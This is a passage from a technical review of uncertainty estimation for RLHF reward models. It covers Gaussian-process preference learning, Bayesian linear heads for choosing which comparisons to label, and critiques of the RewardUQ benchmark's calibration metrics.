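H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 choice and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, averaged over the posterior. Subtracting the second term removes the aleatoric uncertainty.

Houlsby and colleagues had derived a formula for this quantity. Let μ and g be the posterior mean and variance of the reward difference, and scale the rewards so that the noise in a comparison has variance 1. The information is approximately

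h(F(μ/√(1 + g))) − C exp(−μ²/(2(g + C²)))/√(g + C²),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, and C² = π ln 2/2, or about 1.09. The table applies the formula to four pairs.

| Pair | μ | g | Predicted choice | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never compared | 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.41 |
| Compared often, close to a tie | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.14 |
| The same trajectory twice | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
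| Uncertain lead, but clearly ahead | 4 | 2 | 99% | 0.04 |

The first three pairs have the same predicted probability, so a rule based only on how uncertain the answer is would rank them equally. The information rule also favors questions that the person can answer consistently.

Checking every pair from a set of 1,000 trajectories took about 83 seconds per question. Bıyık and colleagues also tested a faster version for finding the single best trajectory. This version always includes the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and searches only for the other one, which took 0.12 seconds.

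### Simulations and a mini-golf study

In the simulations, a program answered up to 200 questions according to a known reward with added noise. When the true reward was quadratic in the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model that also chose its own questions. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process eventually matched the linear model with two and four features, but with ten it still predicted worse after 200 questions.

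Choosing the most informative questions worked better than choosing questions at random. Most randomly generated trajectories were dull, with the car barely moving or the robot missing the capsule, so Bıyık and colleagues built a test set of widely varied trajectories. They note that random questions could look just as good on a test set of mostly dull trajectories. The varied test set is probably more relevant for a reward model that an optimizer will maximize.

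The faster version made the quickest early progress toward the best trajectory in Driver and the swimming task. In Driver, the full search eventually found better trajectories, possibly because the faster version ignores regions whose rewards it underestimates. Thompson sampling also did worse than the full search in Driver, and eventually in the swimming task. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it often compared trajectories with similar rewards, which produced noisy answers. The true rewards in these tests were random draws from the Gaussian process prior, so the model's assumptions were more accurate than they would be for real people.

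Ten people then taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, and the robot did not know the scores or where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the features. Each method learned from 15 comparisons per person. The table shows the accuracy on five further random comparisons per person and the participants' ratings of the final shot on a scale from 1 to 9, with standard errors.

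| Method | Accuracy | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The advantages of the first method were statistically significant. The linear model could not have succeeded for many participants, because a linear reward always has its maximum at an extreme speed and angle, and some targets were in the middle. The comparison with random questions is better evidence about the uncertainty estimates, because only the questions differ. It suggests the variance was good enough to choose useful questions, but doesn't test whether it was calibrated.

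Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features, and their model becomes slow with many features or comparisons. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommend Gaussian processes for choosing comparisons when there are up to about ten features. They suggest linear models for very high dimensions, which would include a language model's embeddings.

### Matching users with language models

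Much of this difficulty goes away when there are only a few dozen items. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) places a Gaussian process over a set of language models instead of over their responses. Its system, CUPID, helps a user find the best model for a particular application. In each round, the user writes a prompt, sees two models' answers and picks the better one.

The reward of a language model is its usefulness to that user, and the kernel measures how similar two models' capabilities are, so a choice between two models also provides information about similar ones. CUPID uses the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation, then compares the two models with the highest upper confidence bounds. It keeps a separate estimate for each of several possible user objectives and weights each by how well it explains the choices so far. The selection score also adds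 a bonus for models that fit the user's written remarks and subtracts penalties for expensive or recently used models.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with 20 users simulated by a language model and a pool of 25 OpenAI models. CUPID found a suitable model every time, including in a version without written remarks. A baseline similar to LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, succeeded in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of user. With a pool of 17 strong models from several providers, CUPID succeeded every time at an average cost of 3.1 cents, while the baseline succeeded 20% of the time at an average cost of 4.5 cents.

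In blind tests with 51 people, CUPID reduced costs, and participants rated the models it chose about as highly as the baseline's choices or higher. Its advantage was greatest when users' goals were hard to put into words.

None of the reported variants removes the uncertainty bonus, so these results don't show how much the variance contributed. It has no effect in the first round, because every model starts with the same mean and variance, and only the user's remarks and the prices distinguish them. The kernel also doesn't depend on the content of the responses. If a model gives one poor answer to an unusual prompt, CUPID lowers its estimate of that model, and of similar models, for the whole application.

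## Bayesian linear heads that choose which comparisons to label

A Gaussian process fitted to comparisons slows down with thousands of distinct responses, and its length scale is hard to set for long embeddings. A Bayesian linear head has no length scale, and the size of its precision matrix depends on the embedding dimension d, not the number of comparisons. Researchers have used such heads mainly for active learning, in which the model chooses which pairs annotators compare next.

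### The precision matrix for comparisons

Let z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With a linear head, the reward difference is wᵀz, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on z. Given a Gaussian prior with precision λ, which has the role that α had for numeric labels, the most probable weights minimize

(λ/2) wᵀw − Σᵢ ln logistic(wᵀzᵢ).

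The Laplace approximation takes its precision matrix from the second derivative of this loss. Let pᵢ be the fitted probability of choice i. The derivative of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the second derivative is

H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

H replaces the matrix A from linear regression, and the variance of the reward difference for a new pair is v(z) = zᵀH⁻¹z. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the annotators' choices affect H only through the fitted weights.

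The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a lead of one point, 0.045 for three points and 0.007 for five. One comparison between responses with tied predicted rewards therefore adds as much precision as five or six comparisons with a three-point lead. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so a small change in the weights affects the predicted probability most for a near-tie. A clear favorite wins under almost any plausible weights, so seeing it win adds little information about them. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

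### Dropping the weights p(1 − p)

Some methods replace H with λI + Σzᵢzᵢᵀ, which omits the factors that depend on pᵢ. Those factors change whenever the fitted weights change, so each refit requires recomputing H from all the earlier comparisons. Without them, a new comparison only adds zzᵀ to the matrix, and a Sherman-Morrison update gives the new inverse. The matrix also doesn't depend on the answers, so a developer can plan a whole batch of questions in advance.

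The disadvantage of dropping the p(1 − p) factors is that the variance becomes too small. Each factor is at most 1/4, so the sum without them is at least four times as large, and where the data outweigh the prior, the variance is at least four times too small. If most comparisons have a three-point lead, it is about 22 times too small. In a direction without any data, both versions give a variance of 1/λ, so dropping the factors exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar responses.

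If all variances shrink by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, so the error has little effect on the choice of comparisons. The error does matter when a developer subtracts the standard deviation from a score. Multiplying every zzᵀ by a constant 1/4 keeps the updates incremental and gives the right variance for ties, but the variance is still too small when the fitted leads are large.

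### Two selection rules

The simplest rule is to ask about the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, which means the largest

v(z) = zᵀH⁻¹z.

D-optimal design, a criterion from classical statistics, chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of H. The region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det H, so a larger determinant means a smaller region. If the fitted weights stay the same, a new comparison changes H to H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Factoring out H leaves the matrix I + p(1 − p)H⁻¹zzᵀ, which multiplies the vector H⁻¹z by 1 + p(1 − p)v(z) and does not change any vector perpendicular to z. Its determinant is the product of these factors, so

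det(H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ) = det H × (1 + p(1 − p)v(z)).

For a single question, D-optimal design therefore picks the largest p(1 − p)v(z). The two rules differ only by the factor p(1 − p).

Suppose embeddings have two entries and λ = 1. In 16 comparisons, the responses differ by 1 in the first entry only, and the annotators split eight to eight. In eight more, the responses differ by 1 in the second entry only, and the annotators always choose the one with the higher value. The fitted weights are (0, 1.48) and H = diag(5, 2.21). The table shows three candidates for the next question.

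| Pair | z | Predicted choice | v(z) | p(1 − p) | Increase in det H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5.0% |
| B | (0, 3) | 99% | 4.08 | 0.01 | 4.7% |
| C | (1, 1) | 81% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 9.9% |

The uncertainty rule ranks the pairs in the order B, C, A, and D-optimal design ranks them C, A, B. A third common rule, uncertainty sampling, does not use the variance and picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, which is A. Without the factors p(1 − p), the precision matrix would be diag(17, 9) and the variance for B would be 1.00 instead of 4.08.

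D-optimal design ranks B last because the fitted weights give its likely answer a probability of 99%. But those weights are uncertain, and averaging over the plausible ones lowers the probability to about 94%. Early in training, when the fitted weights can be badly wrong, the rule may give low priority to the questions that would correct them.

### Rare prompts

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the uncertainty rule to choose both the prompt and the responses. Its algorithm, APO, finds the pair of responses with the largest v(z) for each prompt, then selects the pair with the highest value across all prompts for labeling.

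They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, each of N prompts has two responses. The difference between the better and the worse response is z = (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights point along (0.5, 0.87), so the better response's reward is higher by the same amount on every prompt. With N = 1,000 and 50 randomly chosen comparisons, there is at least a 90% chance that the annotators never see the rare prompt and always choose the better response. The fitted weights then point along (1, 0) and rank the worse response higher on the rare prompt. Under the uncertainty rule, one label along (1, 0) makes the rare prompt the most uncertain, so it would be labeled second.

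Das and colleagues prove that APO's error on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. This measure makes choosing comparisons at random look particularly bad, even though in the example random choice gets 999 of 1,000 prompts right. Random choice is a serious problem only if the rare prompts are important.

A batch version of APO produced better language models than choosing comparisons at random did. The experiments used GPT-2 on movie reviews and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. APO's main analysis assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed embedding. *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues that this assumption is limiting because the rewards behind language model alignment are highly nonlinear.

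### Coverage and moderate reward differences

Shen and colleagues allow for a nonlinear reward by training a small neural network on top of fixed language model embeddings. They apply the selection rules to the network's last layer and retrain the whole network after each batch of labels. Retraining changes the features, which also changes every earlier comparison's contribution to H.

They argue that good training data needs differences z that cover many directions and pairs whose rewards are close enough to leave the answer in doubt. D-optimal design accounts for both, whereas the determinant of Σzzᵀ measures only coverage and uncertainty sampling selects pairs only by how close their rewards are.

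Finding the best batch of hundreds of pairs is a combinatorial problem, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate the determinant with all the candidates, then keep the pairs whose weight in the sum affects it most. This amounts to ranking pairs by p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the weighted sum over the whole pool. Near-copies lower one another's scores because each makes the others less necessary.

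Shen and colleagues used embeddings from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training data came from Anthropic HH, with 40,000 prompts and ten responses to each, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. Each round drew 500 prompts, and the selection rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. They compared eight methods, including random choice, by how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of its top choice. D-optimal design performed best and varied least between runs, whether or not the determinant included earlier comparisons. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

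Letting the rules pair responses to different prompts made every method more efficient, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. Such comparisons can also determine the constant s(x), which comparisons within one prompt cannot. However, human annotators may find it meaningless to compare a poem with an answer about tax law, though a reward model can do so easily.

### Selecting among newly generated responses

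Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose which comparisons to label from responses that the language model has just written. Their reward model is built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They apply the Laplace approximation only to the roughly 512 weights of the head, so the variance omits uncertainty about the roughly 6 million weights below it that training also adjusts.

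For each prompt, the method picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by a weighted average of two scores. The exploitation score favors strong responses. The exploration score is the variance of the predicted probability that the first response wins. This variance is roughly [p(1 − p)]²v(z), so it favors near-ties even more than D-optimal design does.

The prompts came from a version of Anthropic HH. An existing preference model, PairRM, replaced the human annotators. The baseline compared two randomly sampled responses. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out comparisons. The results with 1,400 labels are averages of three runs, and those with 3,500 come from one run.

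| Weight on exploitation | 1,400 labels | 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| 0.5 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.8 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| Random pairs | 56.1 | 54.9 |

Every version beat choosing pairs at random, but the best result with 3,500 labels came from the version that did not use the exploration score. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model has enough data. The variance still influences the choice of the first response, and no version chooses both responses by their mean scores alone, so the variance's contribution is unclear. The random baseline also got worse with more data, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

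### Ensembles and redundant batches

Early results for language models were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of a 417-million-parameter model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random and requested a label for the one it rated most informative. After 4,096 labels, choosing pairs by ensemble variance, Thompson sampling or uncertainty sampling had not significantly outperformed choosing them at random.

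To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew exactly. The ensemble's uncertainty had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Uncertainty sampling probably failed for a different reason. Annotators disagree much more about some summaries than others, so a prediction near 50% often reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels cannot reduce.

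Large-scale labeling works in batches, and a rule that scores each pair separately fills a batch with similar pairs. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. When they selected batches by the information rule of Houlsby and colleagues, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. On the Reddit data, this rule again did no better than random choice, even with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

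Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts from thinly covered parts of the embedding space. For each prompt, it measures the distance to the prompt's k-th nearest neighbor in the whole pool and counts how many prompts within that distance it has already selected. Isolated prompts get a larger bonus, and a prompt's bonus shrinks each time BAL-PM selects another prompt within that distance. The distances never change, so BAL-PM needs to calculate them only once.

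BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on Reddit posts. On news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same for all three backbone sizes. BAL-PM estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, but the redundancy problem applies to linear heads too.

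A linear head can partly correct for redundancy by adding p(1 − p)zzᵀ to H after each selection, without waiting for the answer. The correction is weak because one choice carries little information. In the two-dimensional example, D-optimal design would select pair C or near-copies of it 15 times before switching to A. This repetition is sensible if the reward is linear, since repeated questions average out the annotators' noise. Otherwise, the model would probably learn more from a wider range of prompts. BAL-PM's bonus encourages this variety without relying on the reward model, but it could favor nonsensical prompts if they lie far from all the others.

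### Uncertainty about which response is better

A large variance does no harm if the model already knows which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build their selection rule on this observation. They calculate a confidence interval for each reward difference and pick the pair with the largest

c√v(z) − |ŵᵀz|,

where ŵ is the fitted weight vector and c sets the width of the interval. This quantity is positive only if the interval contains zero, and it measures how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

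The new rule can require far fewer labels than the uncertainty rule. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different weight, and the true lead is 1 in all of them except one, where it is a small ε. The uncertainty rule distributes labels almost evenly across the pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every pair right. The new rule stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

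The value of c affects which pair the rule chooses first. In the example with pairs A, B and C, the rule chooses A, the tie, when c = 2. When c = 3, the interval for B also includes zero, and the rule chooses B first.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee on the number of labels. The main term in the guarantee is the smallest value, over all ways of dividing the questions among the pairs, of

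max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z/(wᵀz)²,

where w is the true weight vector and H here is the weighted average of p(1 − p)zzᵀ under that division, with p calculated from w and without the prior. A problem with moderately clear preferences thus needs fewer labels than one with many near-ties. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun prove that no method that is reliable on all such problems can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which is about 3 if the true leads are at most three points and about 19 if they reach five.

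The guarantee is only of theoretical interest because the other terms are so large. With 100 pairs, 15 features and a 5% chance of error, the formula requires about five million labels for the warm-up phase alone. Zhao and Jun used a practical version with 75 warm-up labels for their synthetic tests.

They tested the simple rule on Anthropic HH with a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using batches of 50 labels over 50 runs. Heads trained on the comparisons it chose predicted held-out choices better than heads trained with five alternatives, including random choice, APO, D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the trained heads picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, two larger reward models generally scored the simple rule's picks higher, although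 some differences were within the margin of error.

In a synthetic test, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random choice. The hardest 40 of the 100 pairs had small reward differences and varied along the same two directions. Uncertainty sampling used most of its questions on these pairs and learned little about the rest. The test measured success by whether estimated reward differences were larger than their estimated uncertainty, which favors methods designed to reduce that uncertainty.

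### Tracking uncertainty below the last layer

A linear head treats the embedding as fixed, so its variance leaves out uncertainty about the layers below. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) includes that uncertainty without using a covariance matrix over all the network's weights. Its method, PreferenceEKF, lets the weights vary along only 200 directions. It finds these directions by training briefly on eight labels and analyzing how the weights move. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

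PreferenceEKF keeps a Gaussian distribution over the 200 coordinates and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a method from signal processing that treats each label as a noisy measurement. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, V the noise variance, and g the difference between the gradients of the two rewards multiplied by p(1 − p). Each label changes Σ to

Σ − Σggᵀ Σ/(gᵀΣg + V).

This has the same form as the Sherman-Morrison update, so the method doesn't need to revisit earlier labels. But it uses a constant V of 0.07, whereas the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p). A comparison between tied responses therefore adds at least 3.6 times as much precision as it would in H. Dropping the factors p(1 − p) causes a similar error.

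Zhou and Bıyık tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated robot control tasks, with small neural networks as reward models and 60 further labels per task. A run took 12 minutes, compared with 355 minutes for a Laplace approximation over the whole network. PreferenceEKF also predicted held-out choices better than the Laplace approximation, an ensemble of five networks, and dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. It did about as well as a method that samples the weights of the last layer.

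The next table shows how much each method's normalized area under the learning curve improved when it chose its questions by the information rule instead of at random.

| Method | Gain over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

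PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing its questions instead of using random ones, and the gain was not statistically significant. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling did better than with random questions when the questions were those with the most disagreement between sampled models or the most uncertain predicted answer. The ensemble gained the most from choosing its questions but still finished 0.05 behind PreferenceEKF, which would have beaten it even with random questions. On these tasks, the method of learning from the labels mattered more than the choice of questions. Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

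## A benchmark of Bayesian linear heads against ensembles

Active learning experiments use different backbones, datasets and selection rules, so their results are weak evidence about which method estimates variance best. *RewardUQ*, which a team at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, tests a Bayesian linear head and three alternatives on the same backbones and preference comparisons. It measures how often each method is right and whether it is confident at the right times.

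### Four methods and ten backbones

Each method estimates a reward r and a standard deviation u for each response, and combines them into an interval r ± βu, where β scales the width.

| Method | Source of the variance | Backbone | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear head | Frozen | 32B |
| Small-head ensemble | 20 small neural networks | Frozen | 32B |
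| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of low-rank adapters | Adapted | 4B |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the final layer | Fine-tuned | 4B |

Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices that change a model's behavior without changing its original weights. The dropout method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

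Both ensembles include a penalty that keeps each member close to its random starting point, so that the members don't all converge on the same solution. A second penalty keeps the scores centered on zero. Without it, members could differ by a constant added to every score, which has no effect on comparisons.

Six of the backbones are general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models further trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The training sets are UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and a dataset made for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). The test set is RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

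The team chose the settings for each backbone on UltraFeedback and reused them for the other two datasets. It discarded settings with poor calibration, then picked the remaining one with the highest ranking score.

### Confident answers and the ranking score

The win rate, w, is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate, CT, is the share of all pairs that the model gets right with confidence, and the confident-false rate, CF, is the share it gets wrong with confidence. The ranking score combines them:

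RS = CT/(w + α(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + αw).

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, whatever the win rate. A larger α gives accuracy more influence. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2.

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. The next table shows what could happen as its intervals narrow while its scores stay the same.

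| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | RS, α = 0.2 | RS, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 64 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Zero width | 80 | 20 | 0.40 | 0 |

For the medium intervals, the calculation with α = 0.2 is 0.64/0.84 − 0.08/0.36 = 0.54.

The zero-width model doesn't estimate its uncertainty, yet with α = 0.2 it scores higher than the same model with wide intervals. If its accuracy rose to 90%, it would score 0.62 and beat the medium intervals as well. A method can therefore rank highly because its rewards are accurate, even if its variances are poor.

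### Calibration of predictions and of bounds

Expected calibration error groups test pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome. Suppose half the predictions are near 90% and come true 84% of the time, and the other half are near 60% and come true 58%. The error is then 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04. This calculation uses the reward but not the variance.

The version for bounds does use the variance. If one response has the interval 1.5 to 2.5 and the other 0 to 1, the difference between their rewards lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The logistic function turns this into a probability between 62% and 92% that the first response is preferred. Pairs with a lower bound near 62% add nothing to the expected bound calibration error if the first response wins at least 62% of the time. If it wins only 57% of the time, those pairs contribute an error of 0.05. Upper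 bounds work the same way.

Both errors can be low for a useless model. The first counts every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has zero error. The second penalizes only intervals that are too narrow, so a model whose bounds are always 0% and 100% also has zero error. Both measures also test calibration only on average, not for each response.

On RewardBench, the calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. These limits are looser than the 0.05 and 0.01 that the team required on UltraFeedback, so calibration may have worsened somewhat on the new data. The main exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, where the bound error rose sharply. Smaller backbones gave many predictions close to 50%, which helps keep the calibration error low.

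### The importance of the backbone

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the small-head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset the team had used to tune both methods. The ensemble had three hyperparameters to tune and the linear head had two, so the ensemble may have fitted UltraFeedback more closely.

The backbone mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the backbone did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones. On general-purpose backbones, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which also train layers below the head. The linear head's overall lead therefore probably comes from the Skywork backbones and from models above 4 billion parameters, where it was compared only with the small-head ensemble.

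A general-purpose model learns embeddings that help it predict the next token. Two answers that differ in one false statement may have nearly the same embedding, so a linear head would need large weights to give them very different scores. A reward model's embeddings, by contrast, already contain a direction that corresponds to preference, because its original head had to compute the score from them. A new linear head can learn this direction from relatively few comparisons.

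The Skywork backbones were also trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. The linear head's precision matrix includes only the comparisons used to train the head, so its variance doesn't account for the earlier comparisons or any errors the backbone learned from them. If Skywork's data favored long answers, for example, the embeddings could represent length as a sign of quality. The linear head could then give a padded response too high a reward, with low variance.

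A developer who wants a Bayesian linear head should start from an existing reward model. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that it could have achieved better results with a different starting model. The linear head also takes far less computation than retraining the backbone several times, so *RewardUQ* could test it at 32 billion parameters, but could test the adapter ensemble and dropout only up to 4 billion.

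### Diminishing returns from larger models

Ranking scores rose more slowly as the backbones grew. The team attributes this to overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell by less than the confident-true rate rose.

The ranking score also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily as accuracy improves. At 80% accuracy, each percentage point of confident mistakes lowers the score by 0.028, and at 90% it lowers the score by 0.036. Suppose the model with medium intervals improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, while it remains confident in four-fifths of its correct predictions and its confident mistakes stay at 8 in 100. Its ranking score would fall from 0.54 to 0.50. The flattening therefore suggests that larger models' variances improve more slowly than their accuracy, not that their predictions get worse.

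### Different meanings of confidence

The multiplier β was 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the small-head ensemble and dropout. Suppose that two responses have the same standard deviation u and independent errors. The difference between their rewards then has a standard deviation of 1.41u. Their intervals stop overlapping when the rewards are u apart with β = 0.5, and 4u apart with β = 2. If the variances are correct, a comparison counts as confident when the probability that the order is right reaches 76% for the linear head and 99.8% for the ensemble.

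The smaller multiplier might compensate for larger standard deviations in the linear head. But the search for good settings did not vary β, and in the example with 100 pairs, a change in width alone moved the ranking score by 0.17. Some of the difference between methods could therefore come from the multipliers.

A fairer comparison would choose each method's β on held-out data so that all methods make confident mistakes at the same rate, and then compare how many correct predictions each makes with confidence. Pan and colleagues use a related procedure for numeric rewards. They widen the intervals step by step until a chosen share of the rewards in a calibration set fall inside, so the calibration data determine the width, whatever the scale of the original uncertainty estimates.

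The intervals also describe single scores, although annotators' comparisons provide information only about differences between scores. In the earlier example, where eight annotators split evenly, each score had variance 0.6 and the difference had variance 0.4. With β = 0.5, the intervals overlap until the rewards are 0.77 apart, while an interval around the difference with the same multiplier would exclude zero once they are 0.32 apart. The overlap test ignores the errors that both scores share, so it can treat a well-established preference as uncertain.

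Users of the released software face the same limitation. For each response, *RewardUQ*'s code returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound. These are not enough to calculate the variance of the difference between two responses' rewards, although a linear head could supply it with little extra computation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing each response's embedding with the average embedding of all responses to the prompt, so anything the responses have in common cancels.

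### A prior on two different scales

The linear head's variance has another problem. Its weights minimize

average loss per pair + (λ/2) wᵀw,

but the precision matrix for its variance is

λI + Σzzᵀ,

which adds up all the pairs instead of averaging them. Multiplying the first expression by the number of pairs, n, does not move its minimum and gives the total loss plus (nλ/2) wᵀw. The fit therefore assumes a prior precision of nλ, while the variance assumes λ. Unless the software rescales λ between the two steps, the mean and the variance come from different priors.

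With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, *RewardUQ* uses a prior precision of 620 in the fit but 0.01 in the variance. The table compares the standard deviation of one weight under this published formula with its value under a consistent formula, which uses 620 in the variance too and includes the factors p(1 − p) that *RewardUQ* drops. In the covered direction, the two responses in every pair differ by 1 and have equal predicted rewards.

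| Direction | Published formula | Consistent with the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by every pair | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Covered by no pair | 10 | 0.04 |

The published formula halves the standard deviation in the covered direction and multiplies it by about 250 in the uncovered one. Real embeddings lie between these extremes, because 62,000 varied pairs leave few directions completely uncovered. But the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar responses is probably still much larger than it should be under the fitted model.

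Either prior could be wrong. If λ = 0.01 is the intended prior precision, the variance uses the correct prior and the fit shrinks the weights too strongly. Dividing λ by n in the fit would make the two consistent. If the predictions are accurate because of the strong shrinkage, the precision matrix should use nλ instead.

A single λ controls both the size of the weights and the width of the intervals, so tuning it can only find a compromise between the two. The chosen values ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across the ten backbones. Training also made only one pass through the data, so the weights may not have reached the posterior peak, where the Laplace approximation assumes they are.

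The linear head did well in the benchmark despite these problems, and a corrected version might do better. The result is evidence that a linear head can produce useful confidence ratings from a good reward-model backbone with little compute. It is weaker evidence that the head's variance is an accurate Bayesian posterior variance.

### From the benchmark to trained language models

*RewardUQ* deliberately did not train a language model against any of its reward models, because the details of reinforcement learning could hide differences between the uncertainty estimates. However, RewardBench contains fixed responses, and a method that makes few confident mistakes on them could still make many on the responses that an optimizer finds.

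In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each UltraFeedback prompt. They used uncertainty estimates from the small-head ensemble, not the linear head, to choose which two answers a larger language model should judge. They then used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a standard reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's score is the average of four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test.

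| Pair chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Judge's best and worst answers | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Best and worst in random draws from the intervals | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible lead | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain preference produced a worse language model than choosing at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The best pairs for training the language model had a large expected difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that such pairs give a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly strong answers.

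The last two methods use both the predicted rewards and the intervals. They matched or beat the method that takes the judge's best and worst answers, which requires the judge to score all 30 answers instead of two. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they also produced better language models than random selection did with 60,000. But no method tested chose the pair with the largest difference in predicted reward without using the intervals, so the predicted rewards could account for most of the reduction in labeling.

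## A Gaussian process layer trained inside an 8-billion-parameter preference model

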